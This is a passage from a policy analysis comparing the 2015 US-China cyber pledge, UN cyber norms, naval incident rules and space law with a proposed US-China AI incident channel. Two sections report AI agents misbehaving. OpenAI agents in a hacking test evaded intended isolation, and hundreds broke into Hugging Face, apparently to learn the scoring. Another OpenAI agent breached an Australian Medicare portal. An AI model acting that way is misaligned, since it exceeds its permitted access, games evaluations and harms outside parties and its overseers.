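The decline looks more like an effect of the pledge in percentage terms. The count took 31 months to fall by 60%, from about 60 to 24, and then only eight months to fall by nearly 60% again. However, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that FireEye told Reuters the sharpest drop came in the summer before the agreement. China may have been trying to avoid an embarrassing discovery before Xi's visit, or responding to the threat of sanctions. Since that threat also produced the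 pledge, the monthly figures cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of the pledge.

Public exposure and prosecution fit the timing best, since the decline began soon after the May 2014 indictments. But they may have moved some of the theft rather than ended it. Unnamed officials told the Washington Post in 2015 that the indictments had shifted much of the activity from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency.

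Xi's domestic reforms are another possible explanation for the decline. Some Chinese military hackers also worked for hire, and some of the groups that attacked American companies attacked Chinese ones too. Xi was fighting corruption and tightening his control of the army, so he had his own reasons to stop this. According to The Cipher Brief, China "simply agreed to stop doing operations that it didn't want to continue anyway". But the largest reform, which brought the army's cyber units together in a new Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015, too late to explain the start of the decline.

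The evidence suggests that at least some groups changed targets, although the hackers may also have become harder to detect. Security companies saw more Chinese hacking in other places, whereas greater stealth alone should have made it less visible everywhere. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, reported that Chinese attacks on Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. China could still have kept its most careful hackers for the United States.

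The blog emptywheel questioned the count itself, because companies often discover a break-in months or years after it begins. The figures for the most recent months could therefore rise as more victims called FireEye in. This makes the last part of the decline, the part the pledge might explain, the least certain.

In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chua (2017) checked FireEye's figures against other collections of reported attacks, including Hackmageddon. Chua concluded that the agreement was probably not a watershed but did play a significant role in speeding up the decline. That seems about right for the first two years. The pledge set a clear limit for both governments at a time when China already had several reasons to respect it.

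### Private companies as verifiers

Neither government had agreed to let the other inspect its hackers, so the evidence came from the victims' side. FireEye responded to break-ins, monitored customers' networks and collected data from its security devices. Porter (2017), then FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, wrote in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* that its customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. He conceded that FireEye could have missed some thefts, especially from companies without outside protection, but thought it almost impossible that theft had continued on the earlier scale without any victim or security company noticing.

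FireEye works out who is behind a break-in by accumulating small clues, because it never finds a single decisive one. Its analysts look at how large and skilled an operation is, which tools the intruders use and whether other groups share them. They examine the language settings in malicious software, the hours the intruders work and the servers they rent. They also ask who would want the stolen data. An intruder can plant false clues, but a group that attacks many victims over several years tends to reuse tools and make mistakes.

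Porter thinks it is easier to work out which country paid for an operation than why. The motive mattered under the pledge, which banned only theft for commercial advantage. Navigation software, for example, could help a Chinese manufacturer or guide a missile, and an investigator who sees hackers copy it usually cannot see who receives it. Chinese hacking is also less centralised than outsiders often assume. FireEye describes a mixture of soldiers, contractors, criminals and "patriotic hackers", who sometimes attack the same targets as the government without obvious orders.

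Private companies can help keep an agreement alive by publishing counts of break-ins. Porter argues that a few ambiguous break-ins might have persuaded the American public that China was cheating if nobody had been able to show that the total was falling. He adds that companies can supply information, but only governments can decide whether to accuse another state and how to respond. In June 2016 an Obama administration official said that the government was not yet ready to declare that China was complying, but would take FireEye's report into account.

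FireEye was an American company that sold protection against hackers, and this study counted only groups linked to China, so it gave Beijing no assurance about American conduct. Verifying both countries' conduct would require companies that both governments trusted, or at least a company on each side that published enough evidence for outsiders to check.

### The return of commercial theft

By 2018 several security companies, including FireEye itself, were reporting new Chinese attacks on American businesses. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement (C4ISRNET, 2018). Yet Joyce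 also told an interviewer that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post, and that compliance was not black and white.

Accounts differ on how long the restraint lasted. Segal and Laskai, writing in 2018, describe a three-year hiatus. RUSI's *UN Norms*, an article from a British defence think tank, claims the agreement collapsed within a few months. That claim is hard to reconcile with FireEye's figures, which were still falling in May 2016, and with Porter's report of near-zero theft in mid-2017. The accounts may differ partly because they count different thefts.

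Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the relapse. China may never have meant to give up commercial theft, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit while it moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Or China may have complied until it had little left to gain. The Trump administration had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment, so Chinese leaders could no longer expect compliance to secure good relations.

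RUSI adds that the two governments never agreed on what national security meant. Both thought it justified spying on companies, but China argued that building up its technology base was a matter of national security, which would permit almost any theft of advanced technology. RUSI also notes that China was unable or unwilling to control private thieves.

The dispute over who is hacking whom has continued. In August 2026 the United States seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms. *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More* (de Guzman, 2026) describes an FBI affidavit that alleges a string of operations since 2018. The Justice Department said that a China-based firm ran the platforms and that its clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve,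 Senate* (2026). Even if every allegation is true, spying on the Senate or the Federal Reserve would not break the 2015 pledge, which does not cover ordinary espionage.

China's foreign ministry replied that the accusation lacked evidence. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry in turn accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing to disrupt it. Each government now publishes accusations that the other dismisses, and there is no body both would accept as a judge.

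### The UN's 11 norms

The UN norms cover more kinds of conduct than the pledge and apply to every member state, but they are looser. Governments had been discussing computer security at the UN since Russia proposed a binding agreement in 1998. Six groups of government experts worked on the issue, and the fourth produced the norms in 2015. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), stresses that the norms are voluntary and not legally binding.

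Some of the norms limit what a state does to others, while others concern what it does at home. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a 2025 collection of short essays by specialists, lists the ones that states highlighted in their latest report:

- **Due diligence:** a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations.
- **Critical infrastructure:** a state should not damage another country's essential services, such as power or water, should protect its own, and should respond when another state asks for help.
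- **Supply chains:** a state should take reasonable steps to keep technology products secure, so that buyers can trust them.

States have also agreed on eight confidence-building measures and set up a directory of contact points. A government that sees an attack coming from another country's networks can look up an official to call, who may be able to stop or explain the attack. Rivals could agree to the directory partly because it does not require anyone to admit anything.

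Since 2026 the UN has had a permanent forum for this work, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July. It will hold full meetings every year and a review conference every fifth year. Two smaller groups, one on specific security problems and the other on helping countries build expertise, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* says the most plausible early results are modest, such as turning the directory into a working tool for crises. The forum decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

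A single state can also keep out companies and research groups without giving a reason. In the first round of applications, states blocked 50 of 92 applicants, many of them organisations that run networks or investigate attacks. The Obama-Xi pledge had depended on such organisations for its evidence.

### What the major powers will not discuss

The RUSI article on the UN norms argues that governments reached agreement by leaving out the hardest subjects. UN negotiations routinely exclude espionage and cover offensive operations only in general terms, because no major power will give up either. Perhaps 50 countries now have offensive cyber capabilities. Governments have no agreed way to verify compliance, and the article describes an international inspectorate for cyberspace as technically difficult and politically unacceptable.

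At the UN in February 2025, the United States condemned China for planting software in the networks of American critical infrastructure, where it could cause damage later. China replied by asking whether the United States would state that it had never done the same to anyone. RUSI proposes a norm against planting such software in peacetime, but this would require both countries to give up a military option that each accuses the other of using.

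Louise Marie Hurel, a RUSI researcher who contributed to the 2025 collection, defends the norms as a shared standard. Diplomats build agreement by repeating and extending common language, which governments can then use when they accuse each other. France referred to breaches of the norms the first time it publicly attributed a cyberattack to another state, and Czechia has done the same. States have also expanded the list of recognised threats. After criminals crippled Costa Rica's ministries in 2022 with ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays, states named ransomware as a matter of international security in their 2023 report.

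The defenders have shown that governments cite the norms, but not that they obey them. Nobody has published a series of figures for the norms like FireEye's for the pledge, and it would be difficult to produce one because there is no trace when a state considers damaging infrastructure and decides against it. Still, when a state accuses another of violating a standard that the accused has endorsed, the accusation is harder to dismiss as rivalry, and other states have a reason to join in.

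States also disagree on what should come next. Most want to put the existing norms into practice, while Russia, Iran, Cuba and several others want new rules or a binding treaty. In 2024, some states and outside groups suggested new norms on AI, but none won enough support to be included in the final report.

### A pledge on AI influence operations

Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to agree to limit their use of AI in influence operations, on the model of the 2015 pledge. The word "limit" is a weak point, because each government could claim to be within the limit unless they agreed on a number. The 2015 pledge banned one kind of theft outright, so any confirmed case was a breach.

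The purpose of an influence operation is easier to establish than the purpose of a theft, because the operator publishes the results. It is harder to prove that AI was involved and that a government was responsible. Suppose that 5,000 accounts posing as American voters begin to post about an election. Three kinds of observer might each hold part of the evidence:

- The social media company can see when someone created the accounts, where they log in from and whether they post in step.
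- An AI developer can see whether a customer asked its model for the posts, but only if the operator used a model on the developer's own machines.
- An intelligence agency might find out who paid for the campaign, but may not want to reveal how it knows.

An operator who ran downloaded weights would leave no evidence with the model's developer. The operator would lose little by doing this, since a short political post does not need the strongest model. AI may also remove clues that investigators have relied on, such as clumsy translation or the same text appearing under many names. FireEye often benefited from human error, and a model that writes fluent, varied English makes fewer of the errors that reveal a foreign author.

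A company whose information is stolen also has a reason to investigate. It owns the network, keeps records of who used it and can hire a firm like FireEye. People who read a false post may never learn that anything happened to them, so the social media companies would have to do most of the investigating. They would need to publish regular counts of what they find, starting before the governments signed anything. The 2015 pledge can be evaluated only because FireEye had data from the two and a half years before it.

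Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by leaving AI out of the wording. Each government could promise not to run, or knowingly pay for, accounts that pose as the other country's citizens. This would cover the same campaigns without requiring anyone to prove which software wrote the posts. It would not restrict openly state-run broadcasters, much as the 2015 pledge did not restrict ordinary espionage. Contractors would still be a problem, because a government can deny knowing what they were doing.

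The larger obstacle is that the two governments have less motive to agree than they had in 2015, when the United States said it was giving up nothing and China faced sanctions within weeks. A pledge on influence operations would require both to give up a tool that either might want in a crisis, and Klyman and Piliero suggest no comparable pressure. The history of the 2015 pledge gives little reason to expect such a promise to survive a serious quarrel over trade or Taiwan.

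### Confidence-building measures for AI

Confidence-building measures are less demanding. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 UNIDIR study by Puscas, traces the modern practice to the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and 35 states agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to notify one another of major military activities and exchange information about them. At the time of the study, governments often called for similar measures on AI but had not discussed their content in any detail. In talks on autonomous weapons, some states also worried that voluntary measures would become a substitute for a binding treaty.

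Several cyber measures would transfer easily to AI. European states agreed in 2013 to share lists of the terms they use in cybersecurity, because they feared misunderstandings without common definitions. AI has the same problem with words such as "incident", which could mean anything from a chatbot's rude reply to an attack on a power station. A directory of AI contacts would also be cheap, although it would need to include the companies that run the systems as well as government officials.

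Advance notice may work better for AI than it has for cyber operations. RUSI points out that a cyber operation depends on secrecy and surprise, so no government will announce one beforehand. A large training run, however, does not lose its value when others hear about it. A company might object that notice helps competitors guess its plans, but it could report a run's start date and approximate size without describing its methods.

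RUSI's other criticism is that most states exchanging information through the UN are unlikely ever to attack one another, so their exchanges do little to prevent a conflict. By the same logic, an AI contact directory with 193 members would matter less than a working line between the two leading AI powers, such as the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in 2026. A universal forum could still help other countries learn about incidents that affect them. The current chair of the Global Mechanism also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, so the two forums could at least share expertise.

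A government can break a promise to report incidents by staying silent, and the other government may never find out. It would be most likely to learn of an incident that crossed the border. If an AI agent belonging to a company in one country broke into a hospital network in another, the hospital's investigators might trace the attack to the company's servers. But they could not tell from the clues FireEye uses whether a government ordered the attack, a customer asked for it, or the agent did it while pursuing a harmless task. An agent has no working hours and can write new tools for each target, so even the evidence linking an attack to the agent's operator may be weaker than it would be for a human group.

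The best evidence would be the company's records of the agent's instructions and actions. If the company's government shared those records within hours, the other government would have a reason not to treat the break-in as an attack by a state, though it would have to trust that nobody had altered them. The UN norm on due diligence also supports sharing the records, since it expects a state to act when it knows that someone is using its territory for harm. But the norm applies only when the state knows of the harm, and a government that does not require its AI companies to keep such records or report incidents may not know.

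## Naval incident rules and the US-China channel for AI incidents

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, where they could learn how the rival fleet trained and what its aircraft could do. The fleet being followed tried to drive them away. Ships cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at one another, and aircraft flew low over carriers. Sailors who saw a missile launcher turn towards their ship could not be sure it was a drill.

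In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a short set of rules for encounters between their navies. The agreement is still in force and may be a useful guide for the United States and China, which announced in September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. They have said very little about how the channel will work.

### Collisions and the rules of 1972

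In May 1967 the US destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the American carrier Essex and shortly afterward crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, the same month that a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier Ark Royal. John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

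The agreement applies outside territorial waters. Its main rules are:

- Ships must stay well clear of each other. A ship that is watching another must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, and must not get in the way of a formation, for example when a carrier is launching aircraft.
- Captains must use recognised signals to show what they are about to do. The navies later added a list of coded signals for crews with no common language.
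- Ships must not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and must not shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots must not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side must warn of activities that endanger ships or aircraft, such as missile tests, usually three to five days in advance.

The agreement does not define a safe distance in metres. The Soviet navy wanted a fixed figure, but the Americans thought it would hamper surveillance and lead to arguments over measurement. Captains could manage without one because they already shared the international rules for avoiding collisions.

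The rules also did not cover some dangerous encounters. They include little about submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier Kitty Hawk. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow considered its own.

### The yearly review

After an incident, each navy passes information to the other through the other's naval attaché, the officer who represents it at its country's embassy. Delegations also meet every year to review the incidents. They can compare logs, charts and photographs, and an officer can explain what a captain was trying to do. The meetings are private, so neither side has to defend its captains in public.

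The agreement includes no penalty for a breach and no outside judge. Each navy complies largely because the other can respond to dangerous behaviour with the same behaviour, and because a collision could kill its own sailors. The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts between the two governments stopped.

### How much the agreement reduced incidents

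The figures usually quoted are more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones in the year to June 1983, which would be a fall of roughly 60%. John Lehman, then US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from their earlier level.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from the American side, and "serious" and "potentially dangerous" may not mean the same thing. The number of incidents also depends on how many ships are at sea and how often they meet, which the totals do not show. Relations were improving when the two sides signed the agreement, so captains might have become more careful without it.

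The best evidence that the agreement had an effect comes from the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when about 60 American and more than 90 Soviet vessels crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides. They watched each other closely for weeks without a serious collision. That doesn't prove the agreement prevented one, but captains then had the strongest reasons to take risks and the least time to clear up a mistake.

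Breaches still occur, as in 2016, when Russian aircraft flew within about nine metres of the US destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea. The agreement is nonetheless still in force, although the Soviet Union and most of the ships that sailed under it are gone. It renews automatically every three years, and because it prohibits acts, such as aiming at a passing ship, rather than particular weapons, it still applied after navies replaced guns with missiles.

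### US-China hotlines and maritime talks

The United States and China have had similar arrangements since 1998, with less success. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of that year set up regular talks between the two militaries but did not include rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days. The two countries did not agree on rules for encounters until a non-binding memorandum in 2014.

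The memorandum did not prevent a later surge in dangerous flying. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, whereas the Soviet and American navies had kept talking through worse disputes. The US-China talks resumed in 2024.

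Hotlines have failed in a similar way. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). In February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases the line was available, but China did not want to talk while it was angry or still deciding what to say.

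China also has less reason to want such rules than the Soviet Union had. Soviet ships followed American fleets around the world, so both navies gained from making surveillance safer. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces happen close to China, and Beijing wants American surveillance there to end. Rules that made it safer would make it easier for the United States to continue.

The two countries are in more similar positions on AI, because each has developers whose systems could cause harm in the other. But American companies have the strongest models, so the United States would have more to disclose if stronger models cause more incidents.

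### What the two governments announced

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The current dialogue began on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later.

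At the end of the visit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical but refers to AI throughout. The difference is mostly branding, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But superintelligence usually means a system far beyond human ability, and an official who read the American text that way could exclude most AI incidents so far from the channel.

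The 1972 agreement answered several practical questions that neither text of 2026 addresses.

| | Incidents at Sea Agreement | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Collisions, damage and other incidents between the two sides' ships and aircraft | "Incidents", with no definition |
| Who passes on the information | The two navies, through their attachés | Not stated |
| Deadline | Three to five days' notice of dangerous activities | Not stated, either for a warning or for a reply |
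| Review | A meeting every year | One exchange due in November, with no later dates |

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the Chinese statement gave few details. Trump seemed to want little more than that. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that before meeting Xi, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is".

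### What November added

On 10 November Bessent told a gala in New York that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

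Trump and Xi then met again in Shenzhen. After returning, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

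The word "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approved the targeting software months earlier. In 2024, the United States and China made a narrower and clearer promise that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which could help keep an accident from escalating. She argues that people should not judge them as arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power between the two, or include enforcement or verification.

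Her case rests partly on what each government wants. Both see AI as a source of military advantage and are unlikely to give that up, but both have nuclear weapons and worry about accidents as their armed forces adopt AI. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". A channel could help address their shared worry without requiring either side to fall behind.

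Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes confidence-building measures based on capability, such as exchanges of data and agreements on verification, from those based on behaviour, such as hotlines and regular dialogues. The US-China AI channel is based on behaviour, because it governs how officials communicate and does not require them to reveal what either country's systems can do.

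Others want more from the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks one goal should be agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and stolen models. Brookings considers both proposals too ambitious for the next phase.

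Lonergan's standard seems right for the text the governments published. It also gives reason to expect less from the channel, because confidence-building measures deal with misunderstanding, and much of the danger from AI has other causes, such as companies releasing systems before they can control them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the channel is easily achievable but expects it to do little to slow the competition, and he notes that it excludes the private sector.

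### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

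Both companies are American, so the United States might not have had to tell China about the incident. A rule that covers only incidents with a victim in the other country would not have required it. But Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, so a break-in there could affect them. Chinese laboratories might also run similar tests, and would benefit from knowing that agents in separate compartments had found a way to work together.

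Suppose instead that the agents had attacked a Chinese platform. Its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, apparently coming from American data centres. The two governments regularly accuse each other of hacking, so Beijing could easily have taken this for an attack by a US intelligence agency. A working channel would have had to do the following:

1. OpenAI notices that the agents have left the test and tells a US official within hours.
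2. The official calls a named contact in Beijing, says that the intruders come from a company's test, and gives the network addresses and the time the test began.
3. The Chinese platform checks those details against its own records.
4. OpenAI announces when it will switch the agents off, and the platform sees whether the attack stops at that moment.

The last step would give China evidence it could check for itself. If the attack ended at the announced minute, the company almost certainly controlled the machines behind it. To rule out that someone ordered the attack, Chinese investigators would still need to read the agents' records or trust an American evaluator that had read them. METR published its findings in August, far too late to calm a crisis in its first hours.

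The victim would also need practical help. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help defending itself. Roytburg reports that the team used an open model from China instead. An incident channel could put the attacked company in touch with engineers who know the system, which would be more useful than an assurance between diplomats.

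### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In the second incident, the government that should have given the warning may have known nothing about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine Information Age, reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

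Australia is a close ally of the United States, so distrust between the two governments does not explain a delay of about three months. The US-China channel would not have helped, since it does not include Australia. A similar line between Washington and Canberra would have helped only if OpenAI had told the US government or contacted the Australians itself, because governments can only pass on what someone has told them.

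A deadline would have to specify when it starts to run. If it starts when the company discovers a breach, a company that monitors its agents badly gets the most time. If it starts when the breach occurs, a careful company could miss the deadline before discovering the breach. Regulators could set a short deadline after discovery and also require companies to check their agents' records at fixed intervals.

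A rule that covered only serious damage would have excluded the Medicare breach, despite the prime minister's reaction. The 1972 agreement avoids this problem by prohibiting dangerous acts even when nobody is hurt. An AI rule could likewise cover any agent that enters a foreign government's system without permission, whatever it does there. Compensation is a separate matter. Under space law, states are liable for certain damage.

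Australian investigators would want OpenAI's records of the agent to compare with the portal's logs. Those logs might show that someone entered but not that the visitor was an AI agent, because an agent's requests can look much like those of a person or an ordinary program.

### Ship captains and AI developers

The Incidents at Sea Agreement relies on people who can obey it. An admiral can tell captains the rules and remove any who ignore them. The ships are usually in sight of each other, each flies a flag, and both crews can record what happened, so attribution is seldom in doubt.

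An AI developer has less control over its agents than a navy has over its ships, and often less information about them. OpenAI had intended to keep its agents apart, but they found a way to communicate. Romansky notes that AI systems are often opaque even to their builders, so an unexpected action can look deliberate to a rival. A developer that runs thousands of agents may learn what one of them did only when the victim complains.

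Navies are starting to face a similar problem with uncrewed ships and aircraft. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, warns that most militaries have little experience with such craft, which adds to the risk of accidents and unintended conflict. An uncrewed ship may misread a signal that any sailor would understand. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled partly on the 1972 rules.

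Companies also have reasons to keep quiet that navies do not. Reporting an incident can bring lawsuits, worry investors and reveal to competitors what a model can do. A Chinese company might also fear that the US government would use its report to justify further restrictions. Weeks before the summit, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, according to Lim and Kok. China called the accusation groundless.

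Some companies have nevertheless asked for a reporting system. At the Security Council in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a global alert system that would follow smaller agreements and ways of verifying them. If all companies had a duty to report, an honest company would at least not be the only one reporting its failures.

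The naval meetings were frank because they were private, and keeping reports private might also make companies more willing to discuss AI incidents. But the two navies were the parties most likely to cause an incident at sea and to be harmed by it. If two governments discuss an AI incident in private, the patients or customers whose data an AI agent exposed may never hear about it.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four tasks: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards. Industry representatives would sit in its subgroups. They base the structure on the MMCA talks, a surprising choice given how easily China suspended them. They argue that the two countries can sustain such a forum when it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and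 offers both sides something of value.

A narrow US-China channel would probably start with criminals and accidents rather than military AI. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre of Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends beginning with misuse by non-state actors, where it sees the clearest opportunity for cooperation. In another paper, the centre suggests exploring communication on AI incidents, especially when it is unclear who is responsible. Its researcher Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

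The naval rule on advance notice could also be adapted to tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Before running hundreds of agents in a hacking test, a company could give its government the dates, the network addresses the agents would use and the phone number of someone able to stop them. If an intrusion in another country then came from one of those addresses, the company's government could identify the source in minutes. The notice would have to stay confidential, or criminals could time their attacks to look like part of the test. It would not help with agents that go astray during ordinary work.

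### Notice of large training runs

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests a more ambitious step, an AI version of the Accidents Measures Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. Under that agreement, each side promised to report certain nuclear accidents and give advance warning of some missile launches. The AI version could include notice of major training runs and new military systems that use AI.

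The missile rules show what a useful notice might contain. Under a further agreement in 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile would come down. These details were enough for the other side to recognise the launch as a test, but revealed little about the missile. A notice that gave only the start date and approximate size of an AI training run would also reveal little.

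The two kinds of notice would serve different purposes, however. Notice of a missile test helps prevent someone watching a radar screen from mistaking the test for an attack, with only minutes to respond. A training run is unlikely to cause that mistake, so notice of one would instead give the other country weeks or months to prepare for a stronger model, by repairing software or asking what safety tests the developer planned. It might also prompt that country to speed up its own work or try to sabotage the run.

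Each government would first have to know about the training runs in its own country. When the Lawfare article appeared, an executive order required American companies to report large runs, but the US government has since revoked it. Without a similar requirement, the US government could announce only the runs that companies chose to report.

China has voluntarily given the United States advance notice of at least one dangerous test, the launch of an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But American satellites would have detected the launch within minutes, so China had little to gain from withholding notice. A developer that secretly trained a model, perhaps across several data centres, would have a much better chance of going unnoticed.

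## Space law: state responsibility, liability and weapons tests

No country owns outer space, and an accident or attack there can affect everyone who uses satellites. Governments wrote most space law in the 1960s and 1970s, when almost all spacecraft belonged to the United States or the Soviet Union. The central text is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, whose formal title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*.

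The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not missiles that carry them through space. It also makes governments responsible for what their private space companies do. This is unusual in international law and especially relevant to AI, because companies build almost all AI systems. The 1972 Liability Convention makes governments liable for damage their spacecraft cause. More recently, dozens of states have pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests.

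### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. At least a third of the 24 satellites in orbit or launched in the following weeks suffered damage, according to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026). The Soviet Union was running similar tests. In 1963 the two governments agreed to stop exploding nuclear weapons in space, and in 1967 they agreed not to station them there.

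Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons, or any other weapons of mass destruction, in orbit or on the Moon. States may still own the weapons and the rockets. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that a state may also fire a ballistic missile through space, even one with a nuclear warhead. Article IV allows conventional weapons in orbit, and the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it operates some, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026).

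As far as anyone knows, no country has placed a nuclear weapon in orbit. That is a good record for a rule nearly 60 years old, but the nuclear powers have probably given up little by following it. Their missiles in silos and submarines can already reach cities, and a weapon in orbit would be hard to repair or protect.

### The alleged Russian weapon

A state may give up more by keeping the rule if it wants to be able to attack other countries' satellites. The United States alleged in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency has since repeated the allegation. The agency thinks such a weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026).

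On 23 November 2026, German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. The satellite has reportedly been complete and kept in the Moscow area for several years, and could be in orbit within 60 days. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, cautions that the reports do not quote the intelligence warnings exactly. Readers therefore cannot tell how likely the analysts thought a launch was, or how confident they were.

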